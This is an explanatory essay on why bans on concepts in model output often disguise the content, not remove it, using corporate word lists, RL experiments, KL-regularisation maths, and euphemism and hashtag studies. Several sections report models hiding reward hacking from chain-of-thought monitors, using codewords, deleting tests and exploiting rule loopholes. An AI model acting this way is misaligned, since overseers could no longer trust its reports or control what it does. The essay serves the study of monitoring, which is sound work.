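# Euphemism, Codewords and Semantic Drift under Concept-Level Output Constraints

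## What it means to ban a concept from a system's output

A concept-level output constraint is a rule meant to keep a concept out of a system's output, whatever words would express it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, impose such rules on subjects ranging from serious ones such as weapons to trivial ones such as goblins, and employers imposed them on staff long before that. These rules are hard to enforce because people can search a text only for particular expressions of a concept, and most concepts can be expressed in more ways than anyone can list. If the system still gains something by conveying the concept, or by doing what it describes, the ban may remove the content or only change its form.

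### A shop assistant and a list of words

A ban can be aimed at a concept but enforced only on certain expressions. Suppose a shop owner forbids an assistant to mention defects, but also pays a bonus on every sale that the customer doesn't return, so the assistant still gains when customers avoid the bad kettles. The owner has no time to follow whole conversations and listens only for the words "defect", "faulty" and "broken". The assistant stops using those words and instead tells a customer who picks up a bad kettle that it has its own character, or that the blue one is very reliable. Customers who can take a hint still learn that the kettle is defective, but the owner hears none of the listed words and doesn't notice.

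A 2008 General Motors training document listed 68 words for employees to avoid when writing up possible safety issues, according to Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. The list included "safety", "problem" and "defect", the last because it "can be regarded as a legal admission". Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reports that the replacements included "does not perform to design" for "defect" and "condition" for "problem". Any engineer knows what "does not perform to design" means. In 2014 the US government fined the company $35 million for its delay in reporting a deadly ignition fault. At the announcement, Friedman (2014), the acting head of the road-safety regulator, read out an engineer's email from 2012 in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*. The engineer wrote that a driver's knee could touch the key and turn the ignition off, and that in that position "the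 airbags will not deploy". The passage clearly describes a dangerous defect without using the word "dangerous" or "defect".

A word list can be too narrow or too broad for the concept it is meant to ban. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, began using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. When staff searched a later model's training data, they found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used the same way, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Banning only the word "goblin" would therefore miss the other creatures, and extending the ban to every creature would block legitimate mentions of frogs.

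### The enforcers

The enforcer is whatever applies the constraint in practice. The crudest is a word list, which a program uses to block or mark down any text containing a banned string. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, scores a text for the whole concept and so catches wordings that nobody thought to list. A large language model can do the same work as a judge, using a written description of what to look for. An instruction states the rule in the text the model receives before the user's request, and the model must apply it itself. A penalty in training lowers the model's score whenever a word list, classifier or judge finds the concept, so the model produces it less often afterwards. A probe is a small program that detects a concept in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Many concepts leave a recognisable pattern in these numbers.

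These methods can be combined. To stop its models from bringing up goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged them, filtered creature words out of training data, and added an instruction for a model whose training had begun too early for either remedy. It also published a command that starts its coding tool without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The command would only work if the model still had the habit.

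When a detector reads activations, the choice of model they come from also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists the options: the model being trained, a frozen copy made before training began, or a separate model that receives only the finished text. If the detector reads the model being trained, training can change what the detector measures.

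### What training adds

Most of the evidence on these bans comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a task, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Training doesn't supply a correct answer, so it reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, intended or not. OpenAI's goblins arose this way. A reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

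A penalty is a negative reward. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, used about the simplest arrangement possible:

r = r_task − p_CoT

The first term rewards a correct final answer, and the second penalises certain strings in the reasoning that comes before it. Neither term measures the concept that the strings stand for. Many training runs also add Kullback–Leibler (KL) regularisation, which penalises a model when its output distribution (the probabilities it gives to texts) moves away from that of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. This is meant to stop the output from degenerating into odd strings that happen to score well.

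This reasoning is the chain of thought, which a model writes before its final answer. Developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward in a way its designers did not intend. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) traces the problem to rewards that are imperfect proxies for the true objective. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a coding model whose program fails a test. The model can repair the program or remove the test, and the automatic grader passes it either way.

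A developer who reads a model's chain of thought and finds a plan to delete a test may be tempted to penalise the sentence that states the plan. Developers can also train against the chain of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents cases at Anthropic.

People who receive a rule usually take it as evidence of what its author wants. A shop assistant told not to say three particular words knows that the owner cares about more than those words. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training on reward can instead favour a model that treats the rule as an obstacle. This happens when the monitor is imperfect and violations earn more on average than compliance, even after penalties. Baum analyses incentives and does not establish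 how often real training meets these conditions.

### What can become of the content

A ban can lead to removal, where the forbidden content or behaviour is gone by every available measure and not only the enforcer's, or to disguise, where the enforcer's measure falls but the content or behaviour persists. Many outcomes fall between these two, and the shop has an example of each.

| Outcome | What happens | At the shop counter |
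|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing conveys the content any more | Customers buy the bad kettles unwarned |
| Silence | The subject drops out of the text; knowledge and conduct may stay as they were | The assistant changes the subject, and buys a different kettle for home |
| Synonym or euphemism | Another expression with the same reference takes over; a euphemism is a milder or indirect one that its audience understands | "It has its own character" |
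| Codeword | A word takes on a new meaning by a convention that its users share | Regulars know what "the Tuesday batch" means |
| Implicature | The listener infers the content from the choice to say something, beyond what the sentence literally states | "The blue one is very reliable", in reply to a question about the red one |
| Hidden code (steganography) | Text that appears to be about something else hides a message | A note about the weather whose first letters spell a warning |
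| Unwritten reasoning | The steps vanish from the page and the decision stays the same | The assistant stops muttering while checking the kettles, and still hands over a good one |

Skaf and colleagues produced both synonyms and codewords in small models. When they penalised the asterisk in multiplication problems, the model wrote "times". When they penalised some seventy signs and synonyms, it used a character that looks like an asterisk but has a different computer code. Both substitutes are synonyms because they already meant multiplication. In a second task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without the words "heads" and "tails", and in one run it came to write "R" and "L". "R" is a codeword because no prior meaning connects it with heads.

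To test whether the model used these letters, the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed "R" or "L", regardless of the coin flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the same opening without a letter did not lower accuracy. The reasoning was therefore load-bearing, meaning that the model used its particular words to reach its answer. Reasoning can also be internalised, which means that the model computes what it needs while it writes but the choice of words does not matter. It is vacuous if the writing contributes nothing to the answer.

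Skaf and colleagues call the coin scheme steganographic. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, reserve that word for text that appears to be about another topic. Their definition is more useful because it separates such text from the coin scheme, where a person can work out what "R" and "L" stand for after reading a few lines. They also report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

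Meanings can also shift without a ban. In semantic drift, a system's words come to refer, over the course of training, to different things than they do in ordinary usage, as codewords do, but without anyone having agreed on the change.

None of this requires intent to deceive. Fel and colleagues therefore write "circumvention" instead of the usual "obfuscation". Training routes the signal around the constraint because doing so keeps improving the score. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern in the choice of actions.

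### The message and the action

The examples so far have mostly concerned whether a message still gets through in other words. Discussions of these bans often confuse this with the separate question of whether an action continues after talk of it has stopped. In the shop example, a perfectly obedient assistant keeps customers from learning about the bad kettles, as the owner wants, but has no effect on whether the shop goes on selling them.

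The engineers at General Motors made themselves understood, at least to one another, but the company still did not agree to report the switch until the end of January 2014. Freer language alone would not have fixed the cars, but Friedman thought the training materials could have made matters worse by discouraging the words staff needed to raise an alarm.

The two questions call for different evidence. A reader who can recover the content can settle the question about the message, but settling the one about the action requires looking at what the system does, however skilled the reader. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a clear example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, which would have looked like an improvement to someone who read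 only the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Fel and colleagues make a related distinction between forbidding a model to express a concept and forbidding it to rely on that concept internally. A program that screens job applications may never mention gender and still use it to score applicants. Relying on a concept without expressing it can also be desirable, since a model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it.

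### Telling disguise from removal

The enforcer's reading for a banned concept is low when the concept has been removed and, by definition, also when it has been disguised. Therefore, only a measure that the enforcer did not use can distinguish the two.

Jiang and colleagues produced both outcomes in one programming environment, with a model whose prompt permitted shortcuts. In one run, the penalty came from a detector that scored solutions by the words in them. It initially separated cheating from honest work well, with an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). By step 240 the AUC was 0.14, so the detector was mostly ranking cheating solutions as more honest than honest ones. Cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions, now in code with few comments. A second detector, which read activations and had played no part in that run's training, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.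 The model had disguised its cheating, and the run would have looked successful if judged by the word-based score alone.

They then used activation detectors as the penalty. At strong settings, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, according to a separate language model that judged the finished files. That judge was not fully independent, because its labels had also been used to train the detectors. Hidden tests provide better evidence, since they were not part of the reward or the detectors' inputs. Honest solutions that also passed these tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%. This suggests that the penalty removed most of the cheating, at least over the few hundred training steps the researchers ran.

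A detector can fail even when the model rarely produces the targeted behaviour, so the failure does not prove that the model is disguising it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports runs in which detectors served directly as training penalties. By step 720, every detector failed at its original threshold to flag examples of hacking that the researchers supplied, even in runs where the model still rarely hacked.

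How far does one have to look before calling something gone? Fel and colleagues set out five levels:

1. Reuse the original detector.
2. Refit a detector of the same simple, linear kind.
3. Fit a more flexible, nonlinear one.
4. Look in another layer of the model.
5. Give the input or output to a different model.

In one test, an erasure method was applied to a vision model that classifies birds, to delete what the model encoded about the background of each picture. The scores of the original detector and a refitted linear one dropped to 0.44 and 0.59, near chance. A nonlinear detector still scored above 0.98, so the background information had not been removed, although anyone who tested only the first two detectors would have reported that it had.

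Besides removal and disguise, a third possibility is that the constraint has no effect on the behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to take the hint in over 99% of cases but, in most of the test settings, mentioned it less than 2% of the time, even though they had not been penalised for doing so. A ban on mentioning hints would have had almost nothing to penalise, and a monitor enforcing it would have reported almost no violations from the start. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests a middle case, in which models that hacked often after reinforcement learning mentioned it inconsistently, and generally in passing. If a passing remark plays no part in the hack, a penalty can remove the remark without changing the hack, leaving nothing in the text from which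 a better reader could detect it.

Recognising this case requires knowing how the system behaved before the ban and how it would have behaved without it. Google had some of this evidence from a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, where mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This links the drop in mentions to the pressure. The rise in hacking is harder to attribute, because models trained on an exploitable reward tend to hack more as training continues, whatever happens to their vocabulary.

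## Why optimisation tends to find the nearest permitted expression

When a ban leaves the reward in place, training tends to move the system toward the permitted output that still earns the reward and that it was already most likely to produce. The system therefore usually replaces a banned word with a synonym before it develops a secret code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a general argument for this pattern, and the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning lets us calculate when it should occur.

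### Yudkowsky's argument

In an example on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it can consider more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for administering heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They add the other prohibited drugs to the list, and it begins research on a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. Later it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit it.

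In round i, the system ranks outcomes by a utility function U_i, and the programmers dislike the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, X_i. They add a penalty P_i meant to cover it. Under the new function U_i+1, the system chooses something acceptable until its options grow again. Its next optimum is then very similar to X_i, changed only enough to escape the penalty. For example, if heroin scores well because it produces happiness, penalising heroin does not lower the score of other things that produce happiness.

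The argument applies only to a system that searches for whatever serves a goal, because such a system keeps searching when one option is blocked. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every close substitute. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can make an equivalent check for drugs. Finally, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because checkmate defines winning exactly.

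Training a language model with a penalty on certain words meets all of these requirements, since training searches for high-scoring text and a word list neither covers every paraphrase nor defines the concept. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, which needs to become more intelligent before it finds the next drug, a language model can already write most synonyms when the ban begins, so substitution can start immediately.

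Writers on alignment call a problem patch-resistant when simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else. Whether a problem counts as patch-resistant depends on what people currently know how to build. Yudkowsky argues that if a system fully understood human values, the single instruction to avoid low-value outcomes would cover every case. Without that understanding, he would rather let the system choose among approved kinds of strategy than forbid the bad ones. For a chatbot, that might mean a list of approved replies, which could work for a bank's balance enquiries but not for open conversation.

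Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital that he agreed with the logic but doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He wrote that maximising one quantity and excluding bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". Skaf and colleagues used a reward of this form, though their experiment was meant to study what goes wrong.

### Armstrong's reply

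Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, asked whether a system could learn what a set of patches has in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after the next patch a red one. Armstrong suggested giving the robot all these patches as evidence and having it infer the general behaviour they are meant to forbid. Even the first patch requires some of this inference, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every light. He left open whether patches about things like vases could ever teach a system not to imprison small children, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

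*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this idea some formal support. Its method corrects a faulty reward function round by round, using judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Under assumptions that include comparing every relevant pair of behaviours, the system performs at least as well as a reference policy once a round of repair no longer changes its behaviour. This modest guarantee would not hold on its own in Yudkowsky's story, where the system's behaviour changes again whenever it gains new options.

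Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) test patching more directly in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated environments governed by rules on matters such as drug patents and airline fares, and trained a language model to write strategies that score well under those rules. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers' system wrote a new rule against it, or patch, and added it to a list in the model's prompt. Any strategy that broke a listed rule scored zero. In five environments, they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later strategies kept the same underlying trick but adapted their language to the wording of the patches. The researchers attribute this to many patches covering the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

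The model in these experiments was shown a growing list of patches, which is the material Armstrong wanted a system to learn from. But the reward only measured compliance with each rule as written, so following the spirit of the list would have lowered the model's score. Liu and colleagues also asked the model to judge its own strategies, and it flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It could evidently recognise some of what the rules were for, but the training did not reward it for acting on that.

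The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's view for cases where a patch changes the reward only as literally written, but it leaves Armstrong's proposal largely untested. That proposal needs a system that infers the general rule and a training process that rewards following it. The experiment was also a simulation, in which another language model worked out the consequences of each strategy.

### The optimum under KL regularisation

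Yudkowsky's argument doesn't specify which neighbour is nearest or how strongly training will favour it. For a language model trained with KL regularisation, both questions have an exact answer, at least for a run that reaches its optimum. Such training maximises

J(π) = average of R(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a possible output, R(y) is its reward after subtracting any penalty, π is the trained model's output distribution and π_ref is the reference model's. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's outputs, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of KL divergence lowers the objective.

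The solution, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state it, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output starts with its reference probability, and training multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

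J(π) = β × (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*))

J is highest at π = π*, because Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise. The same exponential form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov and Kappen derived it in control theory, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

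Dividing the solution for one output by that for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Penalising a third output does not change that ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a language model now answers customers in the kettle shop. It can say "defective", use the synonym "faulty", use the codeword "a Tuesday kettle", which we assume customers understand, or stay silent about the defect. It receives a reward of 1 if the customer learns that a kettle is defective and 0 if it stays silent. Using a banned expression carries a penalty of 2, so getting the message across that way gives 1 − 2 = −1. The first row of the table gives the reference probabilities, and the other rows follow from the formula.

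| Setting | "Defective" | "Faulty" | "Tuesday kettle" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| No ban, β = 0.25 | 88.6% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| "Defective" banned, β = 0.25 | 0.3% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Both ordinary words banned, β = 0.25 | 8.6% | 1.1% | 32.1% | 58.2% |
| Both ordinary words banned, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

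The third row comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(R/0.25) and dividing by the total. Before division, "faulty" has a value of 0.10 × exp(4), or about 5.46, and the codeword has 0.001 × exp(4), about 0.055. Silence stays at 0.099, and "defective" falls to 0.80 × exp(−4), about 0.015. The total is 5.63, so "faulty" has a probability of 97.0%. The codeword has the same reward as "faulty" but remains a hundred times less likely, as it was in the reference model.

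Banning "faulty" as well removes the easy substitute, so silence becomes the most likely output. Its reward is lower than the codeword's, but the reference model was 99 times more likely to stay silent than to use the codeword. The probability of "defective" also rises from 0.3% to 8.6%, although its penalty is unchanged, because it no longer competes with "faulty".

Lowering β reduces the advantage of familiar outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues give the β at which two outputs become equally likely as their difference in reward divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. For the codeword and silence, this is 1/ln(99), or about 0.218. The optimum favours silence above that value and the codeword below it. At 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used β, almost all the probability would be on the codeword.

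A harsher penalty doesn't help once it has eliminated the banned words. Raising it from 2 to 20 in the fourth row increases the codeword's share from 32.1% to 35.5%, because "defective" and "faulty" lose the little probability they had. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in their scoring rules by up to 20, the first successful exploit came later, but the model still found most of the known loopholes.

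Banning the words one after the other can make things worse. Suppose the shop trains the model with "defective" banned, uses the result as the new reference model, and then bans "faulty" as well. At β = 0.25, the codeword's share is then 93.7%, compared with 32.1% when both bans apply from the start. This is because the second run starts from a model that rarely stays silent, and training has now applied the reward for conveying the defect twice. Some training recipes, such as ProRL, periodically replace the reference model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines models trained with ProRL.

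### What "nearest" means

Dymetman gives "nearest" a formal sense for rewards that only distinguish success from failure. As β, the weight on the KL penalty, approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on success. Failures drop to zero probability, and the successful outputs keep their relative probabilities. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any that always succeeds. If success means conveying the defect without the word "defective", the distribution is 99% "faulty" and 1% "Tuesday kettle".

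Nearness here depends on probability under the reference model, and only indirectly on meaning. Optimisation tends to find synonyms first because a model that often writes a word usually writes its synonyms fairly often in the same place. If the reference model had learned from a forum where everybody jokes about Tuesday kettles, the codeword might be nearer than "faulty".

Training seems to favour solutions close to the original model even without a KL term. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as correct for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different labellings were equally good. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while staying closer to the original network than training on an arbitrary set of correct labels did. The paper attributes this to sampling,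 because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs the model already produces and so has little opportunity to reach a distant solution. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that when a model can produce several correct solutions, training tends to reinforce the most probable one.

### Three conditions for disguise

The formula and the sampling process together imply that a ban leads to disguised content when the content still earns reward, some unpenalised expression conveys it, and training can find that expression.

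If conveying the defect earns no reward, the pressure towards the codeword disappears. With both ordinary words banned and β at 0.25, silence has 98.7% of the probability and the codeword 1.0%, so the content is nearly removed. Lowering β no longer helps the codeword, because it earns no more than silence. If only "defective" is banned, though, "faulty" keeps about half the probability, because the reference model used it as often as it stayed silent. The ban therefore has to cover the common expressions, but it doesn't have to cover every possible code.

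Training can also reward content indirectly. If a model needs its written reasoning to reach the correct answer, rewarding that answer also reinforces the steps that lead to it.

An unpenalised route matters because a complete ban works in this model. If the shop also penalises the codeword, silence takes more than 99.9% of the probability at β = 0.1. Even imperfect enforcement can be enough. If the enforcer catches "Tuesday kettle" half the time, the average reward for saying it is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the same as for silence, and a higher detection rate makes the codeword worse than silence. This is a simple version of Baum's condition that violations must earn more on average than compliance. "Tuesday kettle" would also earn nothing from a customer who had never heard the expression.

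Whether training finds the route depends on exploration, because reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of outputs that the model samples. The chance of seeing an output with probability p at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the codeword at 0.1%, that is 0.8% in eight attempts and 63% in a thousand. If its probability were one in a billion, a thousand attempts would almost certainly miss it. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so in principle it could produce any text, but many are too improbable to turn up in any realistic amount of sampling. The ban itself can make a codeword more likely to be sampled. In the worked example, banning "defective" raised the probability of "Tuesday kettle" from 0.1% to 1.0%.

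Research on problem solving suggests how strongly this limits training, although solving a problem and finding a codeword are different tasks. In six comparisons, Wu and colleagues found that questions the original model had never solved made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with their starting models and found that such new solutions added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. In a smaller training run, Yang found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem with no correct sample offers nothing to reinforce, so training needs some outside structure first.

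*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved them all. A codeword that never appears in early samples is unlikely to emerge in an ordinary run, but its absence doesn't prove that training can't produce it. A series of bans might act as the stages if each one made a slightly stranger expression worthwhile.

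### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In the kettle shop, before any ban, at β = 0.25, the model says "defective" in 88.6% of its answers and conveys the defect in 99.8%, so counting the word gives the owner a fair estimate of how often customers learn of the defect. After the ban, the word appears in 0.3% of answers, while 98.2% still convey the defect. The count was useful only while there was no advantage in conveying the defect without the word, and the penalty created that advantage.

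The three conditions give some idea of how badly a measure will fail, which the law does not. A word count fails quickly because synonyms are permitted and common. A good classifier leaves fewer substitutes, and if those are rare enough, the model may learn to stay silent before it finds them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end of a perfect training run, which real runs don't reach. Dymetman argues that when the network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, lowering β tends to concentrate the network on a few successful outputs instead of keeping the reference model's proportions. A model might then use one synonym almost exclusively, perhaps not the one that was most common at the start.

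Individual training steps also differ from the optimum. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) analyses a single update that penalises one sampled token (a word or word fragment). The freed probability goes disproportionately to alternatives that were already likely, unless all the alternatives started out equally likely. Penalising "defective" would thus raise the probability of "faulty", or of saying nothing, more than that of "Tuesday kettle", so a rare codeword depends on the reward for content to become likely.

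The formula's largest omission is generalisation between expressions. It assumes training can adjust each expression's probability separately, but a neural network produces them all with the same parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to widen the gap between the preferred one and the other. When they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" could fall sharply, in one model from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, while "Yes" became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. In a more practical test, they trained a Llama model to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two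 responses had the most similar representations largely prevented this.

The effect also occurs outside training on pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds it in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Penalising wrong answers in GRPO could leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes this partly to wrong answers whose representations resemble those of correct ones.

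Under a concept-level ban, a penalty on "defective" may also suppress "faulty", and perhaps the codeword, if the network represents them similarly. The content could then disappear after fewer bans than the formula implies, much as Armstrong hoped. But the same penalty could also suppress a harmless answer that resembles the banned one and raise the probability of something nobody had thought to forbid. The outcome depends on how the particular network represents the expressions, and the reward function contains no information about that.

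## How people reword banned subjects

The kettle-shop calculation assumed that customers already understood "a Tuesday kettle". In practice, an audience has to learn a codeword before anyone can use it to tell them something. A euphemism is easier to follow, but after a few decades it may no longer sound polite. Human language has a long record of both problems, since the linguist Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*, finds euphemism in every human group, past and present.

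### The euphemism treadmill

A euphemism often comes to sound distasteful itself because people use it for the same thing as the word it replaced. *The Euphemism Treadmill* (Pinker, 1994) describes how "water closet" gave way to "toilet", which had meant any care of the body, as in "toilet kit". "Bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory" followed. Each word sounded clean until people had used it long enough to associate it with the room. Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge", and called the process the euphemism treadmill. Sharon Henderson Taylor had already written of a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's entry on *euphemism treadmill*.

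The successive names of an American professional association show when another series of terms changed. When doctors founded it in 1876, its name referred to institutions for "idiotic and feeble-minded persons". The association dropped "idiotic" in 1906, replaced "feeble-minded" with "mental deficiency" in 1933, and replaced that with "mental retardation" in 1987. It has been the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities since 2007. "Retarded" is now an insult, and *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of 19 English terms that became derogatory, classes it with the neutral descriptions that turned into slurs.

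Word histories like these show that the pattern is real but not how common it is. A lexicon of words that became insults leaves out the polite words that never did. *HALTT* also includes "snowflake" and "karen", which were not euphemisms before they became insults. *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021) follows euphemisms through four large collections of English text, but it compares men's and women's usage and doesn't count how many euphemisms become offensive.

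The connotations of words can also improve. "Nice" and "fond" once meant foolish, and "shrewd" meant wicked, as Grammarphobia (2026) notes. "Knight" comes from an Old English word for a boy or servant, an example in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). "Awful" and "awesome" share a root, but "awful" got worse while "awesome" got better, according to *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024). These cases refute the idea that connotations always decline, but they are weak evidence about euphemisms for taboo subjects. "Pass away" is a better counterexample because Burridge counts it as a euphemism today, although death is no more welcome than it was when people began to use the phrase.

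Linguists also disagree about what drives the treadmill. Pinker argues that a new word takes on people's existing attitude to the thing it names, so the replacements should stop once that attitude changes. He wrote that we will know minorities have achieved equality when their names stay put. The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, expects the replacements to continue, because people's opinions change more slowly than their vocabulary and keep attaching to new terms.

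In *Changes In Expressive Meaning*, Schaden argues that the euphemism treadmill has mostly lacked a precise mechanism, and proposes a simulation of one. Speakers in the simulation feel pressure to seem well disposed towards something, so each chooses the most favourable term that listeners will believe. Listeners get used to these terms and discount them, so the most enthusiastic speakers eventually need a new word to stand out. The cycle appears whether the speakers' real attitudes stay fixed or move towards what they profess. If this is right, better attitudes might not stop the treadmill, because overuse would still weaken the words.

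Secret vocabularies change because outsiders learn what the words mean. Burridge cites a White House glossary of more than 2,300 street terms for drugs and drug activity. Drug users need a new term as soon as outsiders understand the old one, though they don't object to the old one themselves. A list of banned words that its owner keeps updating puts similar pressure on the people it covers, and the studies of online filters concern this pressure more than the euphemism treadmill.

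### Hashtags under a ban

In April 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Hashtags are searchable labels, so users who wanted to keep reaching the same people needed labels that the filter would miss but those people could still find. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied what users wrote instead in *Thyghgapp*. Because the ban blocked direct searches for many of the tags, the researchers started from nine related tags that still worked. They gathered 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014 and found 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags.

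Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, measured how much variant spellings differed from the restricted tags by counting the letters a writer would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a tag into its variant. "Anarexia" is one edit from "anorexia" and "anarexyia" is two. Of the 2.4 million posts that contained a restricted tag or a variant, 41.1% had variants one edit away, and about half had variants and no original tag.

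The popularity of the smallest change fits the idea that people, like models in training, first use the permitted expression closest to the banned one. The fit is loose, though, because variants two edits away appeared in only 2.1% of posts, compared with 9.6% for three edits and 10.4% for four. The more distant spellings also became more common over time.

To find out whether the ban had caused the respelling, Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets, 15.0% contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of posts on Instagram. After the ban, use of variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change by a statistically significant amount on Twitter. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had one that was more than a single edit away from the original tag. The two sites had somewhat different users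 and the Twitter sample was small, but the gap is large enough to make the ban the most likely cause.

The ban explains less fully why the spellings kept drifting. Newcomers to the community used the most distorted spellings and moved back towards standard ones the longer they stayed. Those who would stay active for a long time used variants more than those who soon left, and more distorted tags attracted slightly more likes. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Some of them may also have been banned users returning with new accounts. Only this last explanation depends on the filter, since the first two would apply to any group that uses language to mark membership.

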